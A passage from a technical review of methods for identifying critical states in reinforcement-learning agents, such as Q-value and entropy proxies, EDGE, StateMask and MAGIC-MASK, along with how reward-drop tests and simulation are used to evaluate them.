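The probability range ranks X and Y correctly at that temperature because the two actions worth 9 have a large share of the probability in X, while the best action in Y has 99%. But the ranking depends on the temperature. At T = 10, the range is 0.20 in X and 0.17 in Y, so X incorrectly ranks first. Dividing every reward by 10 and leaving the temperature at 1 has the same effect, although it changes only the units of reward.

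The probability range also cannot exceed 1. Suppose that the three bad actions in Y were worth −2 instead of 4. The expected loss from a random action would double from 4.5 to 9, but the probability range would only rise from 0.99 to nearly 1.00. Grushin and colleagues took the logarithm of each probability before subtracting, and used this log-probability range for their A3C agents:

log-probability range = log of the highest probability − log of the lowest probability

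A log-probability range of 5 means the most likely action is about 150 times as likely as the least likely one. When a policy is a softmax of exact Q-values, this range equals the Q-value range divided by the temperature. It keeps rising with the stakes, but it has the same weakness as the Q-value range and ranks X first.

An A3C agent's probabilities need not be a softmax of its Q-values. The logarithm also makes the proxy sensitive to the action the agent is least likely to take. If that action's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the proxy rises by 2.3, although the agent's behaviour hardly changes.

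Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over all the actions:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

Here p₁ is the probability of the first action, and so on. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With four actions, entropy runs from 0, when the agent is certain to take one of them, to 1.39, when all four are equally likely. Huang and colleagues classify a state as critical if its entropy is below a threshold. Unlike the ranges, entropy takes account of every action, but it has the same problem with temperature. At T = 10, entropy is 1.33 in X and 1.35 in Y, so X again ranks as more critical.

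Other methods treat high entropy, rather than low, as the sign of a critical state. *CARL* does this for language-model search agents, and *DiVeR* (2026) does much the same for robots, using the spread of several candidate actions sampled from the policy. Low entropy can be a sign of danger if the policy has learned that only one action is safe, but so can high entropy if the policy is split between actions that lead to different results. A user therefore has to know how an agent was trained before deciding whether low or high entropy indicates a critical state.

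### What goes wrong in trained networks

**Errors in the Q-values.** An error that raises every Q-value by the same amount cancels out in all the Q-value formulas, but errors that differ between actions do not. Suppose four actions are equally good, so the choice does not matter, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will still exceed the lowest by about 2.1 and the mean by about 1.0. With 18 actions, these gaps grow to about 3.6 and 1.8.

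The opposite error can occur when a network has little experience of a bad action. If the network gave a Q-value of 9 to the action in X that is really worth 0, the highest Q-value minus the average would fall from 3 to 0.75 and the range would fall from 10 to 1, so an observer would see no sign of the danger.

A network can also lose a warning signal during training. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tracked the variance of the Q-values as agents trained. They used a continuous version of Karino and colleagues' maze, with a gap 0.3 units wide and moves 0.5 units long, so one move up or down inside the gap takes the agent over a cliff. They compared agents that reduced exploration on a fixed schedule with agents that reduced it only when their average reward improved.

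In the runs shown, the variance at the gap faded as training went on under the fixed schedule but persisted under the adaptive one. The two groups earned similar rewards, so a supervisor looking only at the score would have missed the difference. The cliffs were still one move away, so the faded variance was a false negative caused by further training.

The same thing happened in a highway driving simulator. With the fixed schedule, the variance eventually fell in all four dangerous scenes the researchers set up, while the agents' rewards continued to improve. With the adaptive schedule, it fell in only one.

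Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that agents need varied experience of critical states, including the results of wrong actions. Their maze results fit this only partly. Both groups visited the gap about 6,000 times, but the agents that lost the signal had chosen among the actions more evenly, including the fatal moves up and down, while those that kept it had mostly moved left and right. It is unclear why some agents lost the signal. They also caution that a high variance may reflect the network's uncertainty rather than criticality.

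**Nearly deterministic policies.** Suppose that one action is worth 10 and the other three are worth 9.99. Ordinary training can still produce an agent that takes the best action almost every time. The probability range could then be close to 1 and the entropy close to 0, much as in Y, even though a random action lowers the expected return by less than 0.01. The Q-value formulas give small values here if the estimates are accurate enough to show such a small difference.

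Soft Actor-Critic, the method that Huang and colleagues used to encourage random behaviour, adds a bonus for entropy to the reward:

bonus at each step = α × entropy of the policy in that state

α (alpha) sets the weight of randomness relative to reward. In theory, the best policy under this objective is a softmax with temperature α, using Q-values that also count future bonuses. This gives the probability formulas a justification they lack for ordinary agents. But the readings then depend on α, and a large α can reverse the order of states, as the higher temperature did with X and Y.

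An agent can also collect the entropy bonus without behaving randomly. Many simulated robots accept commands only within fixed limits, and the simulator replaces any command beyond them with the nearest limit. If the upper limit is 1, a policy can spread its commands between 2 and 10, and the robot carries out all of them as 1. The policy's entropy is then high even though the robot always does the same thing. Huang and colleagues found the Q-value formula more reliable, and they attribute this to this kind of exploitation.

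**Duplicate actions.** Some games have several buttons that do the same thing. Suppose Y has a fifth action that is an exact copy of the best one. The agent now splits its probability between the two copies, so at T = 1 the probability range falls from 0.99 to 0.50, below X's 0.58, and entropy rises from 0.05 to 0.72. The expected loss from a random action falls only from 4.5 to 3.6, because two of the five actions are now good, so Y is still more critical than X. The highest Q-value minus the average equals this loss of 3.6 without any adjustment, while the Q-value range stays at 6.

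**Continuous actions.** A steering angle can take any value within its limits, so there is no finite list of actions to compare. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing the actions into a finite set before averaging. This is practical for a single steering angle, but a robot arm with seven joints and five settings for each would have 78,125 combinations. For Walker2d, Karino and colleagues instead drew 1,000 actions at random and calculated the variance of their Q-values.

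A sample of actions gives a reasonable estimate of the average and variance of the Q-values if no rare action dominates them. Sampling is less suitable for the Q-value range, which tends to widen as the sample grows because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme action. If one action in a thousand is disastrous, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing them all. The network also has to estimate Q-values for many actions the agent has hardly ever tried.

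Entropy can be computed without sampling for many continuous policies, but its value depends on the units of the action. Measuring a steering angle in degrees instead of radians adds about 4 nats in every state, so a threshold chosen for one unit doesn't work for the other. Entropy can also be negative for continuous actions, so a value of 0 doesn't mean the policy is certain, as it does for discrete actions.

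**None of the six proxies accounts for how long the errors last.** Each gives one reading for a state, whether the user wants to know about one random action or 32. When the ball is far away in Pong, that reading cannot be right for both. Multiplying it by the number of random actions, n, does not fix this, because later random actions can do far more harm than early ones. Grushin and colleagues report that no existing proxy that they know of uses n, and that most use only the current observation. They suggest that a learned model of the environment could supply the missing information about the future.

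### Testing a proxy by disturbing the agent

Researchers needed a way to compare these formulas before they had a simulated standard. Many used a reward-drop test, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the proxy at each step while the agent plays.
2. Select the steps with the highest readings, either by setting a threshold or by choosing a fixed number of steps.
3. Disturb the agent at those steps and let it act normally at the others.
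4. Record the total reward for the episode.

If two proxies select the same number of steps, the one that leads to the lower reward has found the more damaging moments.

The test comes from research on attacks. Lin and colleagues applied it to DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. They disturbed an agent only when its probability range reached a threshold, to try to make it take its least preferred action. They controlled how often they did this by changing the threshold, which is how they arrived at the average of 25% of steps mentioned earlier. In one Pong example, a disturbance at step 84, when the range was high, made the agent miss the ball, while one at step 25, when the range was low, had no effect on the score.

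The 25% figure shows that most disturbances were unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence that the probability range chose the right steps. Lin and colleagues compared their method with disturbing every step, not with disturbing a random quarter of them. If a few mistakes can lose the game, disturbing a random quarter might also do considerable damage. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues cite a later result by Kumar and colleagues (2021), who reduced an agent's performance by 40% by targeting about 1% of states. These studies were about finding an agent's weak moments and do not establish how much each moment matters.

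Which proxy works better also depends on the disturbance. Suppose a tester can disturb the agent once, in either X or Y. If the disturbance forces the worst action, the loss is 10 in X and 6 in Y, so the Q-value range correctly ranks X higher. If it forces a random action, the expected loss is 3 in X and 4.5 in Y, so the highest minus the average Q-value correctly ranks Y higher. Lin and colleagues pushed each agent toward its least preferred action, so their test is closer to measuring the loss from the worst action than to measuring true criticality.

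Some later tests replace the agent's action with a random one, which takes much less computing and is closer to the definition Grushin and colleagues use. But they usually disturb steps scattered through the episode, while true criticality concerns n steps in a row. Grushin and colleagues also note that the tests disturb each selected step only once, so a lucky random action can make a dangerous moment look harmless. Because the tests focus on steps with high readings, they also tend to miss false negatives.

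A disturbance also changes what happens afterwards. If the agent loses a life at the first selected step, it may never reach the later ones, or may reach them in a different position. The total reward depends on how the disturbances combine, so it cannot be divided into a separate loss for each step. A proxy can score well because it identified one decisive step, even if its other readings are poor.

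## Can a separate model be trained to pick out the decisions that matter?

The formulas in the previous section use the agent's own Q-values or probabilities, so errors in those numbers carry over into the proxy. Several research groups have instead trained a separate model to find the important steps. Some of these models learn from recordings to predict how an episode will end. Others interfere with the agent in a simulator and learn where the interference does harm.

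### Predicting the result from recordings

In 2021, Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, trained a model on finished episodes, each with its states, actions and final reward. Training needs neither a simulator nor access to the agent's network. The model works in three stages:

1. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, turns each step into a list of numbers. A small second network turns the last of these lists into a description of the whole episode.
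2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, turns each step into a single value. It takes account of similarities between steps and between whole episodes.
3. A linear formula combines these values to predict the final reward.

predicted final reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Here f₁ is the value for the first step, w₁ is its weight, and k is the number of steps. Training adjusts all three stages together until the predictions match the recorded rewards. The steps with the largest weights count as the most important.

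In the main version, the weights are the same for every episode, so step 30 counts equally in all of them. This makes sense only if episodes start alike and develop at a similar pace. To explain one episode, Guo and colleagues look for steps that the Gaussian process models as closely related to the highly weighted ones. They also describe a version that calculates new weights for each episode. Both versions work only on finished episodes, so they can help an analyst review a game but cannot warn a supervisor during one.

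Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, did without the actions as well. Their method, the Deep State Identifier, learns from videos of episodes and the return of each one. One network, the return predictor, learns to predict the return from the frames. Another, the detector, gives each frame a score from 0 to 1. The program multiplies each frame by its score, so a frame with a score near 0 almost disappears. Training the detector has three goals:

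- The predictor can still predict the return from the frames that remain.
- The scores add up to as little as possible, so that few frames remain.
- The predictor does badly when it receives only the frames that the detector left out.

The detector marked every frame as critical when trained with only the first goal, and none when trained with the first two. After training, it works without the predictor, but it still needs a whole video as input, so this method can also be used only for review. It doesn't need a simulator, but it needs many recordings. The Pong experiments used 21,500 training episodes of 200 frames each.

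### When a step predicts the result without causing it

A step can contain information about the result even if the agent's choice at that step doesn't affect the result. Suppose an agent in a gridworld, a simple game played on a grid of squares, faces two closed doors. The left door leads to a key the agent needs later, and each door locks behind the agent. The agent picks the left door 90% of the time, and it succeeds if and only if it has the key.

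| Moment | Share of episodes with this frame that succeed | Loss in success rate from a random action |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the two doors | 90% | 40 percentage points |
| Walking on with the key | 100% | 0 |
| Walking on without the key | 0% | 0 |

The frame in front of the doors looks the same in every episode, so it does not help a model predict the result. A later frame that shows whether the agent has the key predicts the result perfectly, even though a random step there would only slightly delay the agent. So a detector that learns from frames alone would mark the later walk as critical and miss the choice of door.

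EDGE also uses the recorded actions, so it could give weight to the choice of door. But the later steps contain the same information, and EDGE's training does not favour the choice over those steps. If the agent picked the left door every time, the recordings would contain no failures, and no model could learn from them that the right door is fatal. This is a serious problem for well-trained agents, whose recordings contain few mistakes.

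Liu and colleagues tested their detector in a more forgiving gridworld, where the agent must open unlocked doors, find a key, open a locked door and reach a ball. The detector's average score was 88% around opening the locked door, 78% around picking up the key, and 54% for ordinary steps. The steps it picked agreed fairly well with those the researchers had labelled critical, with an F1 score (a measure that counts both missed and false detections) of 80%.

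However, opening an unlocked door scored 81% when the agent had the key and only 67% when it did not. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the detector captures the need for the key. But the agent has to open unlocked doors to find the key, so opening them without it may be just as necessary. The higher score may only reflect that an agent with the key is more likely to succeed.

Even a necessary step may not have high true criticality. If a random action makes the agent miss the key, the agent can usually turn around and pick it up. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 due in 20 steps, a two-step delay lowers the return only from 0.82 to 0.80.

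In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marked the last few steps, when the paddle misses the ball, as the most important. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, the mistake that lost the game came earlier, and random actions during the last few steps would have made little difference.

### Learning where random actions do no harm

The way to separate causes from signs is to change the agent's actions and see what happens. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, made this part of training. They train a mask network that decides, at each step, whether to replace the agent's action:

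1. The mask network receives the current state and calculates a probability of masking.
2. If it masks the step, a random action different from the agent's own replaces that action. Otherwise, the agent acts normally.
3. The program compares the total reward with what the agent normally earns.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the mask network to reduce the difference. The agent's own policy stays fixed.

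The objective is to minimize this quantity:

| expected reward with masking − expected reward without masking |

A network that never masks would achieve this trivially, so the method can also add a bonus for masking. After training, a low probability of masking a step means the step is important. In Pong, the network rated frames as most important when the ball was approaching the agent's paddle and least important when it was flying towards the opponent.

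Cheng and colleagues set the weight of the bonus to 0 in five of the ten games they tested, so nothing in those games pushes the network to mask more steps. Its scores there probably reflect how strongly training discouraged masking in each state, which can still give a useful ranking.

The mask network takes only the current state as input, so once trained it can score each step as it happens, with one pass through a small network. Simulation is needed only during training, which took 20,000 steps for Pong and 80 million for the strategy game StarCraft II. If each training step is one step of the game, the Pong network needed about as much simulation as four of the 5,049-step judgements described earlier, and the StarCraft II network as much as about 16,000. The mask applies to one fixed policy, so a user who retrains the agent may have to train a new mask.

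In the example with two doors, a random choice of door would lower the reward, so the mask network would learn to leave that choice alone and mask the walk. This is an important advantage over predicting from recordings. The network's output still differs from true criticality. It is a probability, so a user cannot read an expected loss of reward from it, and like the six proxies described earlier, it does not reflect how long the errors last.

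The score for a step also depends on which other steps the network masks. Suppose the agent has two chances to pick up a key and needs only one. The network may mask the first chance and leave the second unmasked, although masking either one alone would do no harm. Cheng and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which good and bad effects cancel out. If masking one step loses a point and masking another gains a point, masking both leaves the total unchanged, so the network may score both as unimportant.

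*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplified the training. The new objective is to maximize the reward earned with masking, plus a small bonus for each masked step. This removes the comparison with the agent's normal reward, and it cut training time by 16.8% on average. The new objective assumes that a random action is never better, on average, than the agent's own policy in any state, which means that true criticality for one random action is never negative.

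This assumption fails for the flawed Pong agent described earlier. Random actions would help it when the ball comes from the top corner, so the simplified objective would reward the network for masking exactly the steps where the agent makes its mistake. In the 2023 paper's tests, StateMask explained poorly trained agents more accurately than a version that simply maximizes reward. In Cheng and colleagues' 2024 tests, the simplified mask and the original were about equally accurate.

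### Do random actions at the chosen steps cost more reward?

The developers of each method ran their own comparisons, using versions of the reward-drop test. To test EDGE, Guo and colleagues took 2,000 games that the agent had won, found the 30 step numbers that most often ranked as important, and forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 for four other methods that find important steps by predicting the reward. In two games with simulated humanoid robots, EDGE beat the next best method by only 1 and 2 points, less than the variation between runs.

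Cheng and colleagues included two simpler baselines that use the agent's value estimates. One is the highest Q-value minus the average, the formula that Huang and colleagues used. The other is the value of the state, which does not measure criticality. Cheng and colleagues disturbed 10% of the steps in 500 episodes of each game. The table shows by how many percentage points the win rate fell.

| Game | StateMask | Highest minus average Q-value | Value of the state | EDGE |
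|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 36.2 | 0.4 | 63.0 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (one robot runs past another) | 35.9 | 28.9 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 29.9 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 0.3 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 72.0 | 77.3 | 70.0 |

StateMask did best in every game, although in Connect 4 and StarCraft II its lead was within the variation between runs. It beat the Q-value formula by a wide margin in Pong but by only 5 to 7 points in DouDizhu and You-Shall-Not-Pass. The test closely resembles StateMask's training, since both replace the agent's actions with random ones at selected steps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that value estimates change too little from one step to the next to separate important steps from unimportant ones.

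Guo and colleagues reported a fall of 35 points for EDGE in You-Shall-Not-Pass, while Cheng and colleagues found a fall of less than 3. The two studies chose the number of steps to disturb differently and may have used different agents. A difference this large means that a baseline's result in one study may not hold under another study's set-up.

A test that Guo and colleagues call the fidelity test comes closer to true criticality, because it disturbs consecutive steps. The program takes the highest-ranked steps in an episode and finds the longest unbroken run among them. It replays the episode up to that point, takes random actions for the length of the run, and lets the policy finish. Cheng and colleagues write the score so that higher is better:

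fidelity = log(change in reward / largest possible change) − log(length of run / length of episode)

StateMask had the highest fidelity score in all ten games. However, run length can differ between methods, and the score favours short runs. A run that covers 10% of the episode and changes the reward by half the maximum scores 1.6, while a run that covers 1% and changes it by only 6% of the maximum scores 1.8. The score is also the same whether the reward rose or fell.

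Like the attacks by Lin and colleagues, the EDGE attack results and the table include no comparison with randomly chosen steps. Liu and colleagues made this comparison in Pong. Disturbing the 30 frames that their detector ranked highest lowered the win rate by 78 points, while disturbing 30 random frames changed it by 55 points. The second change was presumably also a fall, although the paper prints it without a minus sign. Much of the effect may therefore not depend on which frames are disturbed. Disturbing random frames also did more damage than the four methods that Guo and colleagues compared with EDGE, though Liu and colleagues may have used a different agent.

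Liu and colleagues' detector did worse than random selection on agents it had not learned from. For agents trained from different random starting points, the frames it picked lowered the win rate by 31 points, compared with 63 for random frames. Training the detector on recordings from several policies increased the drop to 85 points. Anyone applying such a detector to a new or retrained agent therefore needs recordings from several policies. Liu and colleagues also report beating EDGE, but they copied EDGE's result from its original paper instead of running it on their own agents.

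They also used the detector to train an agent for Seaquest, an Atari game. The agent normally updated its estimates by looking five steps ahead. When it instead looked ahead to the frame the detector rated most critical within those five steps, its average return rose from 1,987 to 4,147. But looking ahead a random number of steps, from one to five, raised the return to 3,250, so more than half of the improvement could come from varying the number of steps rather than from the detector's choice of frames.

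RICE provides a similar comparison with random choice. It continues training an agent, starting some episodes from the state that the mask rates as most critical in a recorded run and others from the normal start. It also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The method requires a simulator that can return to a chosen state, and an agent that already reaches most of the states a good policy would visit.

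In a driving simulator, the agent's average reward was 10.3 before this extra training. It rose to 11.7 when Cheng and colleagues chose the starting states at random and to 17.0 when they used the mask. In a network defence task, random states lowered the reward from −23.6 to −25.9, while the mask raised it to −20.0. In Hopper, where a simulated leg learns to hop, the agent reached 3,649 with random states and 3,664 with the mask, a smaller difference than the variation between runs.

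These results suggest that the mask identifies states where practice is useful, which is not the same as identifying highly critical states. Cheng and colleagues point out that the agent may already take the best action in a critical state, in which case more practice there helps little.

### Masks for several agents

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends masking to several agents that learn at the same time. Each agent has its own policy and its own mask network, which takes the agent's current observation and outputs a number from 0 to 1. If the number is above 0.5, the agent follows its policy. Otherwise, it takes a random action. The agents regularly share the states their masks have identified so they can avoid exploring the same situations twice. The mask can score steps as they happen, but training takes 10 million steps in simulated environments.

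In Pong, each agent plays in its own copy of the game, so the agents share what they learn but do not act together. Maliha and Hougen also tested a football game in which three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. Cooperation matters more there, because a mistake by one player may be harmless if a teammate can make up for it.

It is less clear how the mask learns which states are critical. Its main training formula is:

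mask loss = (average mask output − 0.5)²

A network that outputs 0.5 for every state has a loss of 0, even though it does not distinguish between states. The method also includes terms for preserving reward and for fidelity, which would have to provide the information about which states matter.

Maliha and Hougen are from a different group than the developers of StateMask and EDGE, so their comparison is a partial outside check on both. Disturbances at the steps each method selected reduced reward by 15% to 16% with MAGIC-MASK, about 13% with EDGE and about 12% with StateMask. The drop was larger with EDGE than with StateMask in all four environments, including Pong, Connect 4 and DouDizhu, where Cheng and colleagues had found the opposite.

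This is weak evidence against StateMask. MAGIC-MASK trains the policy together with the mask, so the agents differed between methods, and the size of the fall may partly reflect how robust each agent was. Maliha and Hougen first treat a larger fall as a sign that a method found critical steps, but later praise MAGIC-MASK for having the smallest fall. They also report an average reward of 22.5 in Pong, although the usual scoring allows at most 21, so they may have measured reward differently.

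## How closely do the cheap measures agree with simulation?

The reward-drop tests in the two previous sections disturb an agent at the steps that a metric ranks highest. They expose false positives, because disturbing steps that matter little reduces the agent's reward only slightly. They cannot reveal false negatives in the same way, because they never disturb low-ranked steps.

Suppose an episode has 3,000 steps, of which 60 are critical, and the test disturbs the 30 highest-ranked steps. Metrics A and B both put 30 critical steps at the top. A ranks the other 30 critical steps next, while B ranks them last. The two metrics get the same result, although B misses half the critical steps. Disturbing 60 steps would reveal the difference, but the tester doesn't know in advance how many steps are critical.

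### Keeping only the important decisions

The opposite test lets the policy act at the highest-ranked states and disturbs it everywhere else, so a missed critical state does lower the reward. *Ranking Policy Decisions* used this test, with the agent repeating its previous action in the lower-ranked states. In Pong, the agent recovered 90% of its normal reward when it made its own choices in 21% of the states. With a random ranking, it needed 79%.

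This test counts the ranking's misses only in total, so it does not show which states were missed or how much each one matters. The agent also plays from unusual positions because the default action keeps replacing its own. In six of the 23 Atari games, the agent never recovered 90% of its reward. The ranking procedure had encountered too few of the states in the larger games, and the agent used the default action in every state the procedure had not encountered.

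*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) applied a similar test to a ranking based on the estimated loss from one random action, which is close to true criticality for n = 1. It compared this ranking with the one from *Ranking Policy Decisions*, which scores states by how often a disturbance there coincides with failure. The two rankings did about equally well in 20 gridworlds with lava, so either they largely agree or the test isn't sensitive enough to separate them. McNamee and Chockler call the work preliminary and say that an exact ranking is intractable for all but very simple policies.

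### Human judgement as the standard

Another option is to ask people which states are critical. Huang and colleagues point out that the set of states a person considers critical is unknown and may differ between people. A yes-or-no label also doesn't show whether one critical state matters ten times as much as another, or how many wrong actions the person had in mind.

People may also judge the situation rather than the agent. Someone watching Pong can see that the ball is close to the paddle, but cannot see that a particular agent will play badly for some time after a disturbance, as the APE-X agent did. But because human labels do not depend on the agent's policy, people can mark a moment as critical even when the agent handles it so badly that random actions would do no worse.

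Human labels reveal false negatives only if someone looks at the moments that the metric ranks low. In their driving study, Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 steps, grouped the 10% of states with the highest readings into ten clusters, and showed people one state from each. To spot a false negative, a viewer had to notice that a dangerous kind of state was missing, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is a heavy burden.

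Their Pong study suggests that people do not easily notice such a gap. Some participants saw a set of critical states that left out balls coming from above. They trusted the policy no less than participants who saw a correct set, though they were somewhat more inclined to take control. Each group had only about 12 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

### Pairing each reading with a simulation

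Grushin and colleagues avoided both problems by simulating moments with low readings as well as high ones. They collected the data as follows:

1. Let the agent play an entire episode and calculate the proxy at every step.
2. Choose one moment from the episode, leaving out the last 32 steps.
3. Simulate the true criticality of that moment for the six values of n from 1 to 32.
4. Record the proxy reading together with the six simulated values.

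For each combination of game and agent, they chose a step at random in 500 of the 1,000 episodes. In the other 500, they chose steps so that the readings would cover the whole range of the proxy about evenly. In each new episode, the program picks the step whose reading is farthest from the nearest reading already picked. For example, if it has picked readings of 1, 4 and 9, and a new episode has readings of 0.8, 3.7 and 6.4, it picks 6.4.

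Each sample makes up for a weakness in the other. The table shows how many moments each sample of 500 would contain on average in an invented game where nearly all readings are low.

| Proxy reading | Share of all moments | Share of these that are critical | Random sample | Evenly spread sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 97% | 2% | 485 moments, about 10 critical | 50 moments, 1 critical |
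| 1 to 5 | 2.5% | 20% | about 12 moments, 2 or 3 critical | 200 moments, 40 critical |
| 5 to 10 | 0.5% | 60% | 2 or 3 moments, 1 or 2 critical | 250 moments, 150 critical |

The random sample contains about ten false negatives but almost no high readings, so it can't show how often a high reading is a false alarm. The evenly spread sample gives a good estimate of that rate, but it has only 50 low readings. There is a 36% chance that none of these 50 is critical, which would make low readings look completely safe.

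Only 2% of moments with low readings are critical in this game, but such moments are so common that they account for 71% of all critical moments. They account for only about 5% of the critical moments in the two samples combined, because half the moments come from a sample that deliberately includes many high readings. Calculating an overall miss rate therefore requires using the random sample alone or weighting the moments to match ordinary play.

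Grushin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by looking at each proxy value separately. Their charts show how true criticality varies among moments with about the same proxy value, so it does not matter how common that value is. Because they smoothed the charts, the result for each value also uses data from moments with similar values. They left out the 5% of moments that the proxy rates as most dangerous because these were sparse and noisy.

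### What the readings showed in two games

Grushin and colleagues describe the relationship between the proxy and true criticality as noisy and weak, and they present it in charts rather than as a single correlation. They used the log-probability range as the proxy for A3C and the Q-value range for APE-X. The Pong agents won by an average of 20 to 21 points, close to the maximum of 21. The Beamrider agents scored about 7,000 points per episode, an intermediate level of skill.

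In Beamrider with A3C, a single random action had little effect unless the proxy was above about 5. With 16 random actions, the harm was noticeable even at a reading of about 1. At that reading, the most likely action is only 2.7 times as likely as the least likely one, so the agent has little preference between its actions. The same low reading can therefore be correct for one random action and a false negative for 16.

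There were also many false positives: for up to four random actions, many moments had a true criticality of about 0, even at the highest readings in the chart. Perhaps only one action was bad, the agent could correct a short disturbance, or the simulation missed a small or rare loss. The agent's policy may also be so poor at that moment that random actions are no worse, in which case a high reading could still be a useful warning.

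Grushin and colleagues argue that false alarms will have only a minor effect in practice because high readings are rare during ordinary play. This rarity limits the number of false alarms, but not the share of high readings that are false alarms. In the invented game above, readings over 5 occur once in 200 moments, but 40% of them are false alarms.

In Pong with A3C, true criticality did not rise steadily with the proxy. In the chart for n = 4, the network's readings between 4 and 8 appeared too low for how much those moments mattered. The agent already has a strong preference at these readings, with its most likely action between about 55 and 3,000 times as likely as its least likely one. Grushin and colleagues add that the small number of possible rewards in Pong may contribute to the uneven curve.

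This agent was almost unbeatable, so a high score does not guarantee a good proxy. One likely reason is that an error in the probability of the least likely action distorts the proxy but barely affects the score.

In Pong with APE-X, the proxy distinguished best between moments at middle values of n, the number of random actions. True criticality was fairly low at small n even when the proxy was high, and substantial at large n even when the proxy was low. This fits the game, since the paddle can usually recover from one wrong move, while 32 random moves are likely to cause trouble wherever the ball is. Moments would therefore be about equally critical at either extreme, which makes them hard for a proxy to separate.

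### Comparisons still missing

Grushin and colleagues studied only one family of proxies, the gap between the highest and lowest output of the agent's network. They did not compare this gap with the variance of the Q-values, the highest minus the average Q-value, entropy, or trained models such as EDGE, and they leave other proxies to future work. Both games are deterministic, so the results may not carry over to tasks that involve chance.

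They also trained only one agent for each combination of game and algorithm. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues found that agents with similar rewards can differ in whether their Q-values still signal danger, so a second A3C agent might have a different weak range in Pong.

Several later studies compare importance measures or check them against a reference, but they do not rank rival proxies by how well they match true criticality. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) used several measures to rank whole runs of two simple control tasks, then examined each measure's top five runs. In Acrobot, where a jointed arm swings up to a target, these runs lasted an average of 70.0 steps for the Q-value gap alone, 73.2 for a measure using entropy, and 68.8 for the best measure. The differences are small, and examining only the top five runs cannot reveal false negatives.

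*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) compares its scores with a known reference in a small task where an agent fetches a key and opens a door. Over 1,000 runs, the scores peaked at the same points as the reference. But the reference defines critical states as those where improving the policy would raise performance most. A dangerous state that the agent already handles perfectly is not critical by this definition, even though its true criticality can be very high.

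*CARL* reports that states with high simulated criticality have clearly higher action entropy than states with low criticality. This is closer to the missing comparison, but it covers only one proxy in language-model agents. The difference between the two groups also does not show how many critical states an entropy threshold would miss.

Tasks built around a known solution may give a more exact reference. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) constructs tasks whose optimal policy and value function are known in advance but hidden from the learning agent. A tester could use these to calculate the loss from one random action when all other actions are optimal, without the noise of repeated simulations. The tester would still have to simulate to measure the loss under the agent's own policy. Ouerdane and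 colleagues developed the tasks to compare learning algorithms, not criticality proxies.

### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would test every proxy on the same agents and moments, against the same set of simulations. The proxies have different units, so their values can't be compared directly. A rank correlation avoids this problem by comparing only the order of the moments. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the proxy and the simulation put all the moments in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

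A proxy can have a high rank correlation with simulation and still miss every critical moment. Suppose 20 of 1,000 moments are critical, and a proxy puts the other 980 in perfect order but ranks these 20 at the bottom. Its rank correlation is still 0.88, because the other 980 dominate the calculation.

Unreliable simulation results may also cause a low rank correlation. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) tested whether repeated simulations agree, using a language-model agent in a text-based household game. At each of 172 moments, Zhang compared the agent's action with four alternatives, simulating each action 16 times, and then repeated all the simulations with new random seeds. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of results was 0.736, but the rank correlation was only 0.330. Ties were common, and few individual differences were distinguishable from zero.

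This limits how well any proxy can appear to do. In the simplest model of measurement error, each set of results is the true value plus independent noise. Even a perfect proxy would have an ordinary correlation of about √0.736 = 0.86 with one of the sets. The limit for the rank correlation is probably lower, although this formula does not strictly apply to ranks. A comparison should therefore report how well repeated simulations agree with each other.

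A supervisor who can check only a certain share of all moments (the alarm budget) also needs to know how many critical moments a proxy misses. A moment is critical if its simulated loss is above a chosen tolerance. The miss rate is the percentage of critical moments that the proxy leaves out of the budget. The table below gives the miss rates for the invented game above.

| Share of moments flagged | Perfect proxy | Invented proxy | Random choice |
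|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (readings above 5) | 82% | 89% | 99.5% |
| 3% (readings above 1) | 0% | 71% | 97% |

With the smaller budget, the proxy misses 89% of critical moments, but even a perfect proxy would miss 82% because there are more critical moments than the supervisor can check. With the larger budget, the proxy does far worse than a perfect proxy would. Without the columns for a perfect proxy and a random choice, a reader could misjudge both results.

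Fixing the budget also prevents a proxy from looking better just because it raises more alarms. *ValueFormer* (2026) used a similar control to compare two versions of a model that detects a robot's mistakes. Both versions raised false alarms on 5% of video frames. The version trained only on manual annotations flagged 35% of mistakes before the human operator took over, while the version that also learned from earlier takeovers flagged 95%. But the test also used takeovers as its standard, as *ValueFormer* acknowledges, so part of the gain may come from learning when operators tend to step in.

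Studies should report the rank correlation and the miss rate separately for each perturbation length n. In Pong with APE-X, an average over all six values of n would hide that the proxy works best at middle values. The best proxy may also change with n, since the highest Q-value minus the average suits a single random action but has no such advantage for 16.

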